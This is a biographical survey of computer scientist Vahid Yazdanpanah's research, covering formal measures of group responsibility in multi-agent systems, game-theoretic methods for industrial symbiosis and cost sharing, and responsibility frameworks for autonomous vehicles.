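# Vahid Yazdanpanah: career and research in multi-agent systems

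## Studies and the work on group responsibility with Mehdi Dastani, 2011–2019

Vahid Yazdanpanah is a computer scientist who studies how groups of software agents and people coordinate, and which of them are responsible for what happens. He is an assistant professor (lecturer) in the Agents, Interaction and Complexity research group at the University of Southampton and a visiting lecturer at the University of Twente in the Netherlands.

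A multi-agent system has several decision-makers, software or human, whose actions affect one another's results. A fleet of driverless cars is one example, and a committee taking a vote is another. A coalition is a group of agents that can choose its actions jointly, and its strategic ability is what it can bring about or prevent whatever the others do. For example, two members of a five-person committee cannot force a motion to fail, even if they want it to fail and it does, because the other three can always outvote them.

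*Formal methods for responsibility reasoning in multiagent systems* (Yazdanpanah and Dastani, 2021) distinguishes two forms of responsibility by time. Forward-looking responsibility concerns who can or should ensure something in the future. Backward-looking responsibility concerns an outcome that has already occurred, and involves blame and praise. For example, a hospital assigns forward-looking responsibility when it draws up an on-call rota, while an inquiry into a death on the ward tries to establish backward-looking responsibility.

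### Education and the link to Utrecht

The earliest degree listed on Yazdanpanah's university profiles is an MBA from the University of Greenwich, taken from 2011 to 2012 in a joint programme with the Dutch institution Saxion. Yazdanpanah then studied for a master's in artificial intelligence at Utrecht University from 2013 to 2015, and names Mehdi Dastani, a computer scientist at Utrecht, as the supervisor. The profiles list no undergraduate degree and give no title for the master's thesis.

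Yazdanpanah then moved to Twente for a doctorate on industrial symbiosis, in which one firm's waste becomes another's input, but kept working with Dastani. Henk Zijm, one of the doctoral supervisors, joined the two on a conference abstract, *Graded group responsibility* (2016). Yazdanpanah's publication list at Southampton also includes a 2017 paper with Dastani and Sebastian Sardina on enforcing norms, the rules that steer agents' behaviour. Yazdanpanah and Dastani's main work together is three papers on responsibility, from 2015, 2016 and 2019.

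### Putting a number on partial power

Suppose a committee of five unanimously passes a harmful motion. If any one member had voted against it, the motion would still have passed four to one. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) uses a common test for individual responsibility, which an agent meets if the outcome occurs and the agent could have prevented it by acting differently while everyone else acted the same. No committee member meets this test, but three members together could have stopped the motion, so it makes sense to ask about groups before individuals.

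Nils Bulling and Dastani defined group responsibility in 2013. Roughly, they held a group responsible for an outcome if it has the power to preclude it and no smaller group inside it has that power too. Under this definition a group is either responsible or not, so two committee members who need one more ally to block a decision are no more responsible than someone outside the committee. In *Quantified Degrees of Group Responsibility*, Yazdanpanah and Dastani set out to measure degrees of responsibility in such cases. The paper went to a workshop in Istanbul in May 2015, for which Noriega and Sensoy (2015) edited the pre-proceedings, *COIN@AAMAS2015*. Yazdanpanah was still using a Utrecht student address.

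The model underneath is a concurrent game structure, a standard description of a multi-agent system. It has a set of states, a list of the actions open to each agent in each state, and a rule that fixes the next state once all the agents have moved at the same time. To find what the paper calls the structural degree of responsibility of a group C:

1. Find every minimal group that can guarantee that the outcome does not occur. Call such a group Ĉ.
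2. For each Ĉ, work out what fraction of its members are missing from C, and subtract that fraction from 1.
3. Take the highest result.

In symbols, with |Ĉ \ C| for the number of members of Ĉ who are not in C:

degree(C) = max over all Ĉ of (1 − |Ĉ \ C| / |Ĉ|)

If no group can prevent the outcome, the degree is undefined.

On the committee, any three votes against will block the motion, so the minimal groups are the ten possible trios. A pair is one member short of a trio, so its degree of responsibility for the motion's passing is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. A single member has a degree of 1/3, and any group of three or more has a degree of 1.

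The measure is forward-looking, so the 2/3 is the pair's share in a group that could block the motion, as things stand before anyone votes. Two members who go on to vote against the motion have the same degree as two who vote for it. Yazdanpanah and Dastani acknowledge this and left blame for later work. They thought that a court assessing culpability should consider the least power a group had, whereas their formula uses the most.

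The degrees also do not divide a fixed total among groups. The pair has 2/3 and the remaining trio has 1, yet the full committee also has 1. The paper includes a proof that degrees add up properly when only one minimal group can prevent the outcome, but this committee has ten such groups.

Two of the paper's examples make the formula look more debatable than the committee example does. In a ten-seat congress with five Democrats, three Republicans and two Greens, a bill needs six votes and each party votes as a bloc. The Democrats can block it alone, and the Republicans and Greens can block it together. The formula gives the Republicans 3/5 and the Greens 2/5. The paper's justification is that an anti-war campaign with little money would sensibly spend more of it on the larger party. But neither the Republicans nor the Greens can block the bill without the other. The gap reflects their number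 of seats, and it is debatable whether more seats mean more power when parties vote as blocs.

The other example is an operating room where the patient dies if the anaesthesiologist refuses to work, or if the surgeon and the assistant both refuse. Preventing the death therefore requires the anaesthesiologist and either the surgeon or the assistant. All three get a degree of 1/2, although only the anaesthesiologist is indispensable. An agent's degree depends on the single group into which the agent fits best, regardless of how many groups need that agent.

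The paper also defines a functional degree, which measures power that a group does not hold yet. It equals 1/(ℓ + 1), where ℓ is the smallest number of moves after which the group could become a minimal group able to prevent the outcome. If that can never happen, the degree is 0. For example, congress may have to approve a war before the president decides on it. The president has no vote in congress and so no structural share in blocking the bill there, but may hold the only veto one move later, which gives a functional degree of 1/2. The pair on the five-person committee gets 0 because there is no later move. The functional degree is of little use without the structural one, because even the full committee gets 0. The committee can block any decision, but it has members to spare and so is never a minimal group.

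The war example exposes another problem with the definitions. The paper defines the ability to prevent something over a single simultaneous move, and no war can begin during the vote in congress. Taken literally, nobody has to do anything to avoid war in that move. Yazdanpanah and Dastani note that when an outcome is impossible, every group gets a structural degree of 1, from which a campaigner learns nothing. The example needs a notion of ability that covers several moves.

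### Responsibility at a distance

*Distant group responsibility in multi-agent systems* (Yazdanpanah and Dastani, 2016) defines a group's responsibility for an outcome at a distance of a given number of steps. The group must have a joint strategy that avoids the outcome in that many steps and no fewer, and it must have no unnecessary members. The paper won the best paper award at PRIMA 2016, a conference on the principles and practice of multi-agent systems.

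The paper's example is a furnace with three workers, and the outcome to avoid is an idle furnace. In each round, a worker can bring one unit of fuel, make a spark or rest. Lighting the furnace requires three units of fuel and then a spark in a later round. Lighting a cold, empty furnace therefore takes one worker four rounds, two workers three rounds, and all three workers two rounds.

Responsibility therefore depends on the deadline. Yazdanpanah and Dastani reuse the structural formula at each distance, and a single worker's degree is 1/3 at two rounds, 1/2 at three and 1 at four. A manager who can wait four rounds can rely on one worker, but needs the whole crew if the work must be done in two.

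They also distinguish avoiding an outcome once from continuing to avoid it. The lit furnace burns at least two units of fuel a round, so one worker can start it but cannot keep it burning. Two workers can keep it going, which makes them "strictly" responsible for its idleness, in the paper's terms. They also exclude outcomes that are certain or impossible within the given number of steps, which removes the awkward case in which everybody scores 1.

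The later work kept the assumption from 2015 that every agent knows the complete state of the system, including how much fuel is in the furnace and what the other agents have done, though real agents seldom know this much.

### When agents do not know the state of the world

Yazdanpanah brought this problem to a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in April 2018, with a one-page abstract, *Group Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (2018). *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (2019) treated it in full at the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), a main venue of the field. Wojciech Jamroga of the Polish Academy of Sciences and Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan of the University of Nottingham joined Yazdanpanah and Dastani as co-authors of the 2019 paper.

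The 2019 paper counts a group as able to prevent an outcome only if it has a uniform strategy, meaning one in which each agent does the same thing in all the situations that the agent cannot tell apart. A plan that works only if the group guesses the state correctly no longer makes it responsible. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a safe. Knowing that some password opens the safe does not help someone who does not know which password it is.

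In the running example, four community leaders visit a king, each with a pill. N's pill contains 1 gram of poison and E's contains 3, while W's contains 3 grams of an antidote and S's contains 5. Four grams of either substance will kill, and a gram of one cancels a gram of the other. N and E get access to the king's wine first, independently of each other, and then W and S do, also independently. All four drop their pills in, so the wine receives 4 grams of poison and 8 of antidote, and the 4 grams of antidote left over kill the king.

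None of the four could have saved him alone. W and S could have saved him if W had added the pill and S had held back, because the cup would then have stayed below the lethal dose whatever N and E did earlier. N and S could have saved him by both holding back, and so could E and S. N, E and W could also have saved him if E had dropped a pill and N and W had not.

One course of action would have worked for the pair N and W, but it depends on what E does, which they do not know. They do not count as responsible here, though they might have with full information.

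These verdicts are backward-looking. Once the king is dead, a group is responsible if, at some point in the actual sequence of events, it was a minimal group with a uniform strategy to keep him alive. Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the group having been responsible in the forward-looking sense at that point. Blame, which the 2015 paper had postponed, can therefore be defined by adding a history of events to forward-looking responsibility.

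To get from groups to individuals, they use the Shapley value, a standard tool from cooperative game theory. If the four leaders join a coalition one at a time, each leader's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which that leader's arrival first gives the coalition the power to save the king. S gets 1/2, and N, E and W get 1/6 each. They interpret this as more power bringing more responsibility, with the size of the pills as the sign of power. That is only loosely right, because a leader's share depends on how often a coalition needs that leader. N carries 1 gram and E carries 3, but their shares are equal.

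This improves on the 2015 formula because the shares add up to 1 and reflect how indispensable each agent is. In the operating room example, the same calculation gives the anaesthesiologist 2/3 and the surgeon and assistant 1/6 each, which is much closer to what most people would say than 1/2 for all three.

The improvement makes responsibility harder to compute. Deciding whether a given group is responsible is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with the help of a hypothetical device that answers NP questions instantly. The approach is also limited conceptually, because it assumes that the judge who assigns responsibility sees every state and the whole history, even though the agents may not. The paper acknowledges this limit and proposes, as future work, a judge who is also uncertain and who might hold a group responsible only if it is responsible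 in every history that fits the evidence.

### Who could have stopped it, and who did it

All three papers assess responsibility by what a group could have prevented rather than by who actually caused the outcome, and the two approaches can give sharply different answers. In a stock example from the literature on causation, Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy throws harder, so her rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's never touches it. Neither child could have saved the bottle alone, because the other's rock would have broken it. The 2019 method therefore makes the pair responsible and gives each of them 1/2. On the causal account that Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published in 2004, Suzy's throw is the cause and has a degree of responsibility of 1.

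Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss this case and find the equal split intuitive, since the children had the same options and the same power over the bottle. That is persuasive for deciding who could have kept the bottle from breaking, but much less so for deciding who should pay for a new one, because Billy missed.

They also describe their analysis as compatible with the causal one. Later work suggests, however, that a strategic judgment of responsibility cannot simply replace a causal one. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lesperance (2026) define both notions in one framework where several agents act at once, and show that causal, strategic and combined responsibility pick out different cases. Their account also handles preemption, where one cause produces the outcome before another can,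 as Suzy's rock does, and over-determination, where there are more causes than the outcome needed, as in a unanimous vote.

They add that causal responsibility has had much less attention than strategic responsibility. This seems fair for models of many interacting agents. It would be a strange claim about responsibility research in general, because Chockler and Halpern's paper on causal responsibility is nine years older than Bulling and Dastani's on strategic responsibility. In a master's thesis at Utrecht, *A Transition System for Causality and Strategic Responsibility*, Kerkhove (2023) also found little research on causality in multi-agent systems, and put a causal model inside the kind of game structure Yazdanpanah and Dastani had used.

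### Chance and risk

Another criticism is that the 2015, 2016 and 2019 papers assume certainty. In them, a joint action has one definite result, and a group either can or cannot guarantee that it avoids an outcome. Yazdanpanah and Dastani named probabilistic game structures as a next step in 2015, but other researchers developed the idea further.

*On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) measures how much responsibility an agent bears within a joint plan when actions have uncertain results. One measure counts the relevant histories (possible courses of events), and another weights each history by its probability. A third uses entropy, which here measures how fast the number of such histories grows as they get longer. Entropy is useful because probabilities can become uninformative over long runs. If an agent has an even chance of success in each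 round, the probability of succeeding in every round shrinks towards zero, and so does the probability of succeeding at least once in every hundred rounds. The second task is easier, and entropy still distinguishes it from the first. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player cooperates with a probability of 0.75, the measures give different results.

The 2019 paper treats a group as either responsible or not, but it gives individuals graded shares of responsibility using Shapley values. Mu and Oren nonetheless list it among the typically binary analyses from which they say their work departs. They leave the connection between their own measures and Shapley values for future work. Their paper's new contribution is its treatment of chance.

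The most damaging examples come from a 2026 paper on risk by Gladyshev and colleagues, including Dastani and Alechina, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper. All definitions in this family require that the outcome occurred, that the group had a strategy it knew would prevent it, and that no smaller group had one. In one example, a medical adviser has a patient with a 60% chance of dying without treatment. Three available treatments would reduce the risk to 55%, 30% or 10%. The adviser picks the one that reduces it to 55%, and the patient dies. On the standard definition, the adviser is not responsible at all, because no option would have prevented the death for certain.

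The definition can also be too harsh. For example, a self-driving car on a motorway has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed and a 0.005% risk if it speeds up. It could reduce the risk to zero by parking. If it keeps a steady speed and has an accident, it is responsible under the standard conditions because it could have parked.

Gladyshev and colleagues respond with two separate notions of responsibility. The first, responsibility for not choosing the safest option, fits the adviser, who has no excuse for choosing a 55% risk when a 10% option is available. It does not fit the car, which would have to stay parked to avoid responsibility. The second, responsibility for increasing the risk, fits the car. Either notion can apply even if no harm follows, much as the law punishes reckless driving that hurts nobody. Their logic does not determine which notion to use in a given case.

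## The doctorate at Twente on industrial symbiosis, 2015–2019

Yazdanpanah's doctoral thesis, *Multiagent Industrial Symbiosis Systems* (2019), applies multi-agent systems research to companies that could use one another's waste. Yazdanpanah applied for the position at the University of Twente in 2015 and defended the thesis on 27 November 2019. Henk Zijm was the first supervisor, Jos van Hillegersberg the second, and Devrim Murat Yazan the co-supervisor. Dastani, who had supervised Yazdanpanah's master's, sat on the graduation committee.

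The European Union funded the research through SHAREBOX, a project to build an online platform where factories could find and manage exchanges of materials, energy and water. The project ran from September 2015 to August 2019, according to the *SHAREBOX* page of ZHAW, a Swiss university that took part. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the planned tools, which include game theory for sharing costs and benefits. Yazdanpanah writes on an old staff page that the Twente team built decision-support tools for the platform.

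The doctorate also involved teaching. In the thesis preface, Yazdanpanah recalls teaching with van Hillegersberg long before the two did research together, but does not name any courses.

Yazdanpanah also explains his choice of subject in the preface. He writes that technology has produced most of our present wealth, but the way people have used it has created new problems, which technology should now help to solve. The technology he used was the logic and game theory of multi-agent systems, with companies as the agents.

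### Why the market does not arrange it

The thesis introduces industrial symbiosis with an example of three firms, A, B and C. A's excess steam can drive B's turbines, B's waste water can cool C's plant, and C's sludge can replace one of A's inputs. The firms save on waste disposal and supplies.

This tends not to happen through ordinary markets because most waste has no market price. Buyers and sellers normally use a price to judge quickly whether a deal is worth considering. Without one, they have to work it out from quantities, transport, treatment and regulations, and the answer depends on the partner. Yazdanpanah compares this to kidney exchange, where the difficulty is also finding a suitable match. Firms also want an arrangement that lasts, because setting one up is expensive, and it will not last if some of them can do better by leaving.

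In *An Introduction to Engineering Multiagent Industrial Symbiosis Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Yazan and colleagues (2019) conclude that waiting for traditional markets to bring about industrial symbiosis "would be a guaranteed failure". That is too strong, since Yazdanpanah cites successful exchanges in Denmark in his thesis, where the availability of information played a key part. But companies often know little about one another's plans, and the first of the thesis's three problems is how to judge an exchange without that knowledge.

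### Which exchanges are worth negotiating

A recommender system can give a company a long list of possible partners. The thesis's method for narrowing it down is called FISOF, for Formal Industrial Symbiosis Opportunity Filtering. It estimates how far each exchange would exceed the smallest gain that the company would accept. For firm i with partner j, the formula comes to:

surplus = ½(Tᵢ + Tⱼ − O) + Rᵢ − Eᵢ − εᵢ

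T is what a firm now pays to dispose of the waste or to buy the input that the waste would replace. O is the cost of transport, treatment and transactions. The two firms therefore split the net saving equally. R is the firm's subsidy, or its tax if R is negative. E is the firm's extra costs, and ε is the smallest gain it would accept.

The case study is about the Malaysian palm oil industry. A mill throws away 1,000 kg of biomass. A biorefinery could use all of it, and a plant that generates power, heating and cooling could use 900 kg. Either partner could use the biomass to replace an existing input or to start a new production line. The results, in units of currency, are:

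| Exchange | Mill's surplus | Partner's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Biorefinery, replacing an input | 79.79 | 79.79 |
| Biorefinery, new production line | −20.21 | −21.21 |
| Power plant, replacing an input | 92.80 | 88.89 |
| Power plant, new production line | 2.80 | −2.01 |

The mill does not know which use a partner plans. FISOF models this with the same kind of game structure as the responsibility papers, and counts an exchange as promising only if the company can guarantee a good result whatever the partner does. The mill negotiates with the power plant because its worst result there is still 2.80 above its minimum. It declines to negotiate with the biorefinery because it could end up 20.21 below its minimum, and both companies miss a surplus of 79.79.

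The thesis's remedy is a second version, FISOF+, in which companies give their information to a secure third party that looks for options that benefit both sides. FISOF+ finds both exchanges that replace an input. Yazdanpanah suggests that the mill might then deal with both partners, but together they want 1,900 kg and the mill has only 1,000 kg.

The mill's caution also seems excessive. The biorefinery has no reason to build a new production line, because it would then fall short of its own minimum. A mill that knew this could safely negotiate. FISOF covers everything a partner could do, including actions against the partner's interests.

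The case study is also weak evidence that such exchanges are profitable. The mill and the biorefinery would spend 253.68 on transport, treatment and transactions to save 43.70 on disposal and supplies. The exchange is attractive only because each receives an assumed subsidy of 200. Yazdanpanah took some values from an earlier study and assumed the rest, and he presents the case as an illustration of the algorithms.

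FISOF also assumes that partners split the net saving equally. In *Learning strategic cooperative behavior in industrial symbiosis*, Yazan, Yazdanpanah and Fraccascia examine what happens when partners bargain over the split instead. If an exchange saves 100 after costs and each company insists on at least 20, an opportunistic company demands 80, while a "fair" one accepts 20 or more. Two opportunists cannot agree, but every other pairing produces a deal. In simulations of repeated bargaining, companies learned that the fair strategy paid better in the long run, although opportunism could pay more in the short run.

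Luca Fraccascia also worked with Yazdanpanah and Yazan on a framework for simulating industrial symbiosis, and on a review of energy-related exchanges that drew on 682 papers.

### Fair shares and stable shares

An equal split of the net saving works for two firms, but larger groups need another rule. The thesis uses the Shapley value, which the 2019 responsibility paper also used in the poisoned king case. Each firm's share is the average saving it adds by joining, taken over all the orders in which the firms could join.

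Suppose A and B can save 60 together, B and C can save 30, A and C can save 30, and all three can save 120. None of them can save anything alone. There are six possible orders:

- In two of them A comes first and adds nothing.
- In one, A joins B and adds 60.
- In one, A joins C and adds 30.
- In two, A comes last and raises the total from 30 to 120, adding 90 each time.

The average is 270/6, or 45. B's share is also 45, and C's is 30.

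In the thesis, a division counts as fair if it meets four conditions, and the Shapley value is the only rule that always meets them. The shares must add up to the total. Firms that contribute the same must get equal shares. A firm that adds to every group only what it could earn alone must get that amount. And if the firms play two games, each firm's share in the combined game must be the sum of its shares in the two games.

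None of these conditions ensures that the firms will stay together. The division also has to be stable, meaning that no firm or group of firms could do better by leaving. The division above is stable, since A and B get 90 between them and could save only 60 without C. But suppose A and B could save 115 on their own. The Shapley value would then give them about 54.2 each and C about 11.7. A and B would do better to leave, since they would get only about 108.3 between them by staying.

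A stable division does exist in this case. For example, A and B could take 58 each and leave 4 for C. But the Shapley division is not stable, so the firms have to choose between stability and fairness in the Shapley sense.

Sometimes no division of the savings is stable. In the thesis's example, firms i and j can save 4 together, i and k can save 5, j and k can save 4, and all three can save 6. To keep every pair from leaving, the three pairs would have to receive at least 4, 5 and 4, which add up to 13. That sum counts each firm twice, so the three firms would need at least 6.5, but they have only 6.

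### Subsidies, taxes and norms

A government may still want all three firms to cooperate, perhaps because only the full group produces no waste. The thesis therefore adds incentives. Yazdanpanah, Yazan and Zijm had already outlined this idea in *Industrial Symbiotic Networks as Coordinated Games*, presented at AAMAS in Stockholm in 2018. A public authority labels each possible group of firms as promoted, permitted or prohibited, then uses subsidies and taxes to make the promoted groups stable and the prohibited ones unstable.

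They write both the savings and the incentives as rules of the same form: if a group includes these firms and excludes those, add this amount to its value. The authority can then add its incentives to the original game without rebuilding it. The format also makes Shapley values easier to compute.

In the example with no stable division, the thesis proposes a subsidy of 10 for the full group, though 0.5 is enough to make a stable division possible and 1 is enough to make the Shapley division stable. In the earlier example, where A and B could save 115 as a pair, a subsidy of 10 for the full group would raise their combined Shapley share to 115, so they would no longer gain by leaving.

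The thesis's general algorithm instead taxes every smaller group by the full amount it would save, so none has a reason to break away. This always works, but it changes what counts as fair. Once the pairs in the example can save nothing, the Shapley value gives each firm 2, although j originally contributed less than i or k.

*Coordinating Multiagent Industrial Symbiosis* (Yazdanpanah, Yazan and Zijm, 2020) includes companies' freedom in the market among the aims of a good system. A tax that takes everything a pair of companies could save also fits poorly with that aim, because it leaves them very little freedom.

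If the authority promotes two groups that share a firm, the incentives for one can undermine the other. Yazdanpanah proves in the thesis that all promoted groups can be stable together if none of them overlap. If firms form a taxed group anyway, perhaps because they distrust a member of the promoted one, the authority can keep none of the tax and pass it on to promoted groups that did cooperate.

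The 2019 paper with Dastani describes two ways to enforce a norm besides taxes and subsidies. An authority can make the forbidden action impossible, which may suit exchanges of nuclear waste, where no violation is acceptable. Or it can give firms time to repair a violation by paying compensation lower than the penalty. The paper also suggests fining the firms that were able to prevent the bad behaviour, which is close to the idea behind the responsibility papers but adds a penalty.

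### Who pays for the platform

The third problem, which arises once the exchanges are running, is how to pay for the online platform that the firms share to find partners, support negotiations and monitor contracts. Firms can split transport costs by distance and treatment costs by the energy used, but the cost of a platform has no such physical measure.

Yazdanpanah, Yazan and Zijm, in *Transaction Cost Allocation in Industrial Symbiosis*, start from the philosopher John Searle's distinction between physical and institutional facts. The distance between two factories is a physical fact. That one of them is powerful is an institutional fact. They therefore give each firm two scores and charge it according to the average:

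1. The firm's share of the savings, with each exchange's saving split equally between the two partners.
2. The firm's share of the network's total closeness centrality. A firm's closeness centrality is the number of other firms divided by the total number of steps needed to reach them all through the network of exchanges.

The thesis applies this to six firms from a SHAREBOX cluster, with the names removed and some values changed. If the platform costs 100, firms 1 to 6 pay 19.06, 12.08, 13.55, 32.86, 9.76 and 12.70. Firm 4 pays the most because it trades with all the others and is involved in most of the savings. Firms 3 and 6 have equal savings, but firm 3 pays slightly more because it has two partners and firm 6 has one.

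Yazdanpanah sums up the principle as "with great power comes great responsibility", but the figures only partly support this. Firm 4 has 41.2% of the savings and pays 32.86% of the cost, while firm 5 has 5.9% of the savings and pays 9.76%. Centrality varies much less between firms than savings do, so including it shifts some of the cost onto small firms.

The shares are Shapley values, which normally take a long time to compute because the formula considers every group that a firm could join. In a network of six firms, each firm could join 32 groups, and in a network of thirty, more than 500 million. The thesis proves that the same shares can be calculated directly from the two scores. Computing time then grows roughly with the cube of the number of firms, which is manageable for a large network.

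The thesis also proves that the division is stable, on the strong assumption that the platform costs the same for any group of two or more firms. A group that left would then have to pay the full cost itself. If a small group could run a cheaper platform, it might do better to leave. Yazdanpanah leaves the case where costs vary with the group to later work.

The University of Twente lists four papers from 2020 by Yazdanpanah, Yazan and Zijm on coordination and transaction costs, so the three continued this work after the defence.

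### Tests with companies, and limits

The research produced two tools for SHAREBOX, one to help companies compare ways of carrying out an exchange and another to help them divide its costs. Project partners from industry and universities tested both in a series of workshops, sometimes entering extreme values. Some wanted to use the tools alone before a negotiation and others with a partner, so the team added modes for both. The team also wrote instructions and prevented partners from seeing each other's private data.

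Yazdanpanah reports a preliminary verdict that the tools had commercial potential. The thesis omits the companies' names and exact dates for confidentiality. It also gives no figures on how well the tools performed. The workshops show that companies could use the tools and had useful comments on them, but not that the tools led to better deals.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* lists 26 exchanges in operation by the end of the project, with €14.12 million in cost savings and 515,500 tonnes of waste avoided. These results cannot be credited to the thesis, because they cover the whole project, which also ran workshops where companies looked for exchanges, and the first 17 exchanges date from its initial pilot phase.

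Yazdanpanah acknowledges several other limits. FISOF handles only pairs of firms. The coordination method assumes a single policy, although real policies can conflict, and he leaves testing the method on realistic cases and in simulations for later. How to spend a limited subsidy budget is also an open question. All the methods need information about what firms can do and what it would cost them, which may have to be estimated from data. He also notes that firms may turn down a profitable exchange because they do not trust the partner, and suggests adding trust to the models.

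## The move to Southampton and the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, 2019–2022

From July to October 2019, shortly before the doctoral defence, Yazdanpanah visited Nick Jennings at Imperial College London. Jennings had argued in 1992 that responsibility could help coordinate software agents. Jennings had headed Southampton's Electronics and Computer Science department before moving to Imperial in 2016, according to Jennings's *Curriculum Vitae*.

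The two soon published together on who should do which task and who is responsible if a task is not done. A three-page outline, *Task Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2020), appeared at AAMAS in May 2020, and the full method followed in September in *Multiagent Task Coordination as Task Allocation Plus Task Responsibility* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2020). The other authors were Yazan, Zijm and Shaheen Fatima of Loughborough University. The full paper does not mention the visit, so it is unclear how much of the work began at Imperial.

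### Assigning tasks and tracing failures

The earlier papers on responsibility asked who could have prevented an outcome. The task paper also asks whose job it was. In its example, parents ask Alex, Bob and Cathy to organise a picnic, with home-made food, a drive to the countryside and a tidy spot to sit. The method, called TasCore, has four steps:

1. Check that the whole group can achieve the goal, given what its members know. Three children can manage a picnic but not a festival.
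2. Split the goal into parts. For each part, find the minimal groups with a uniform strategy that guarantees it, as in the 2019 paper on responsibility.
3. Give each part to one of these groups. If two groups share a member, check that together they can do both tasks.
4. Later, look for parts that remain undone, and go back through the history to find which groups had them.

The method assigns the food to Alex and Bob, the driving to Cathy, and the tidying to Alex and Cathy. If the family arrives with nothing to eat, Alex and Bob are responsible and Cathy is not, even if she can cook. The method gives tasks only to groups that can do them, because it would be unfair, for example, to blame Cathy for failing to drive if she has no licence.

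The paper again uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility within a group, giving Alex and Bob 1/2 each. Yazdanpanah and colleagues reject an equal split because members differ in what they know and can do. But their formula depends only on which groups had the task, so it always produces an equal split when just one group had it. If Bob cooked and Alex did nothing, each would still get 1/2. The shares differ only if several groups had the task at different times. For example, if the parents later assigned the food to Alex and Cathy as well, Alex would get 2/3, and Bob and Cathy 1/6 each.

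In the paper, Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that no group has a rational reason to abandon its task. They assume that agents prefer to do their tasks whenever they can, which is already most of the conclusion. They acknowledge that an agent might limit its own abilities to avoid getting a task, and suggest adding rewards. Whoever assigns the tasks also needs complete information about every agent's abilities and knowledge.

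### Posts and projects at Southampton

The task paper gives a Southampton address, so Yazdanpanah had probably joined the university's Agents, Interaction and Complexity group by September 2020. The university profiles do not give the exact date. A journal article in a November–December 2021 issue describes Yazdanpanah as a postdoctoral research fellow, while *Dr Vahid Yazdanpanah*, a university profile archived in 2022, gives the title of assistant professor. The lectureship probably began in late 2021 or early 2022, although author notes are sometimes out of date when printed.

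Yazdanpanah lists research fellowships on two projects. One was at the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub), which coordinated a British research programme on such systems. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body, funded it. In *From Intelligent Agents to Trustworthy Human-Centred Multiagent Systems*, Divband Soorati, Gerding and colleagues (2022) count the Hub among the major investments behind the Southampton group's work on trustworthy systems since 2005. That work included saving energy in homes, controlling swarms of robots and making machine learning safer.

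The other fellowship was on AutoTrust, a project about vehicles that exchange data with one another, roads and people's phones. For example, according to the University of Southampton's *AutoTrust* page, a car that stores its driver's medical records could help paramedics after a crash. But large collections of personal data are vulnerable to theft, so the project investigated how little personal data a service needs to run safely, and whether that amount could change with the risk. Yazdanpanah worked with Enrico Gerding and Sebastian Stein, both then associate professors in the group, on how to verify that connected vehicles can coordinate themselves. All three also contributed to a paper on privacy and trust in such networks.

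Yazdanpanah was also a co-investigator on ARGOS (AI-assisted Resilience Governance Systems). The profiles give only the project's name and this role. Yazdanpanah's publications from the time include work with Bruce Edmonds on resilience under deep uncertainty, and with Sara Mehryar and Swenja Surminski on resilience in cities, but it is unclear whether either was part of ARGOS.

### One accident and four forms of responsibility

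Most of Yazdanpanah's best-known work from these years is in position papers, which propose research directions and report no new experiments. An early version of this work, *Responsibility ascription in trustworthy autonomous systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021), won the award for best abstract at a symposium at North Carolina State University. *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) received a special mention in the AAMAS track for speculative ideas. Its other authors were Stein, Dastani, Catholijn Jonker of Delft University of Technology and Timothy Norman, the head of the Southampton group.

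In *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021) distinguish four forms of responsibility by what each requires:

| Form | Could have avoided the outcome | Knew enough to avoid it | Had the task | Broke a norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Yes | – | – | – |
| Blameworthiness | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
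| Sanctionability | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

An example from *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) shows how they differ. A blue driverless car turns right at a junction and hits Alice, a pedestrian it could not see because a building blocked its view. A red driverless car could see Alice and was also heading towards her, but the blue car reached her first.

The blue car is responsible for hitting Alice because it could have avoided her by stopping or turning left. It would not be responsible if its brakes had failed and barriers had blocked every other path. However, if the blue car had stopped, the red car would have hit Alice. The two cars together could have kept her from harm, so each has a 1/2 share of the responsibility for a car hitting her. Responsibility therefore depends on whether the outcome is "the blue car hits Alice" or "a car hits Alice".

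Dastani and Yazdanpanah write that Chockler and Halpern's causal approach would also give each car 1/2. This is true only if the causal model leaves out which car arrived first. If the model includes the order of arrival, the case is like that of Suzy's rock, and the blue car's turn is the cause.

If the red car had warned the blue car and both had still driven on, Dastani and Yazdanpanah would assign each a blameworthiness of 1/2. If the red car stayed silent, they consider it unreasonable to hold the blue car responsible, because it had no strategy for avoiding the harm. They add that the blue car might still be at fault for not asking the red car, or sensors on the building, what was round the corner.

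This leniency does not fit the formal definition they cite from the 2019 paper. The blue car did have a uniform strategy, because stopping works whether or not Alice is there. *Different Forms* applies this reasoning to a crash between two cars with limited knowledge and finds both blameworthy because each could have stopped. By that standard, almost any car that hits something is blameworthy, like the car on the motorway that could have parked. To separate bad luck from carelessness, a model needs to include the probability that the blue car should have assigned to someone being there.

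**Accountability** depends on who had which task. Suppose a road authority had told the red car to warn others about pedestrians. The red car saw Alice and could have sent a message, so it is accountable for the missing warning, while the blue car is not. If the red car had delegated the task to a car that could not do it, the red car might still be accountable for the poor choice.

**Sanctionability.** Suppose a norm forbids hitting pedestrians and sets a fine of $100,000. The blue car is sanctionable if it is blameworthy for breaking the norm. Such norms are also meant to settle conflicts with tasks, such as when stopping for Alice would make the car late for a waiting passenger.

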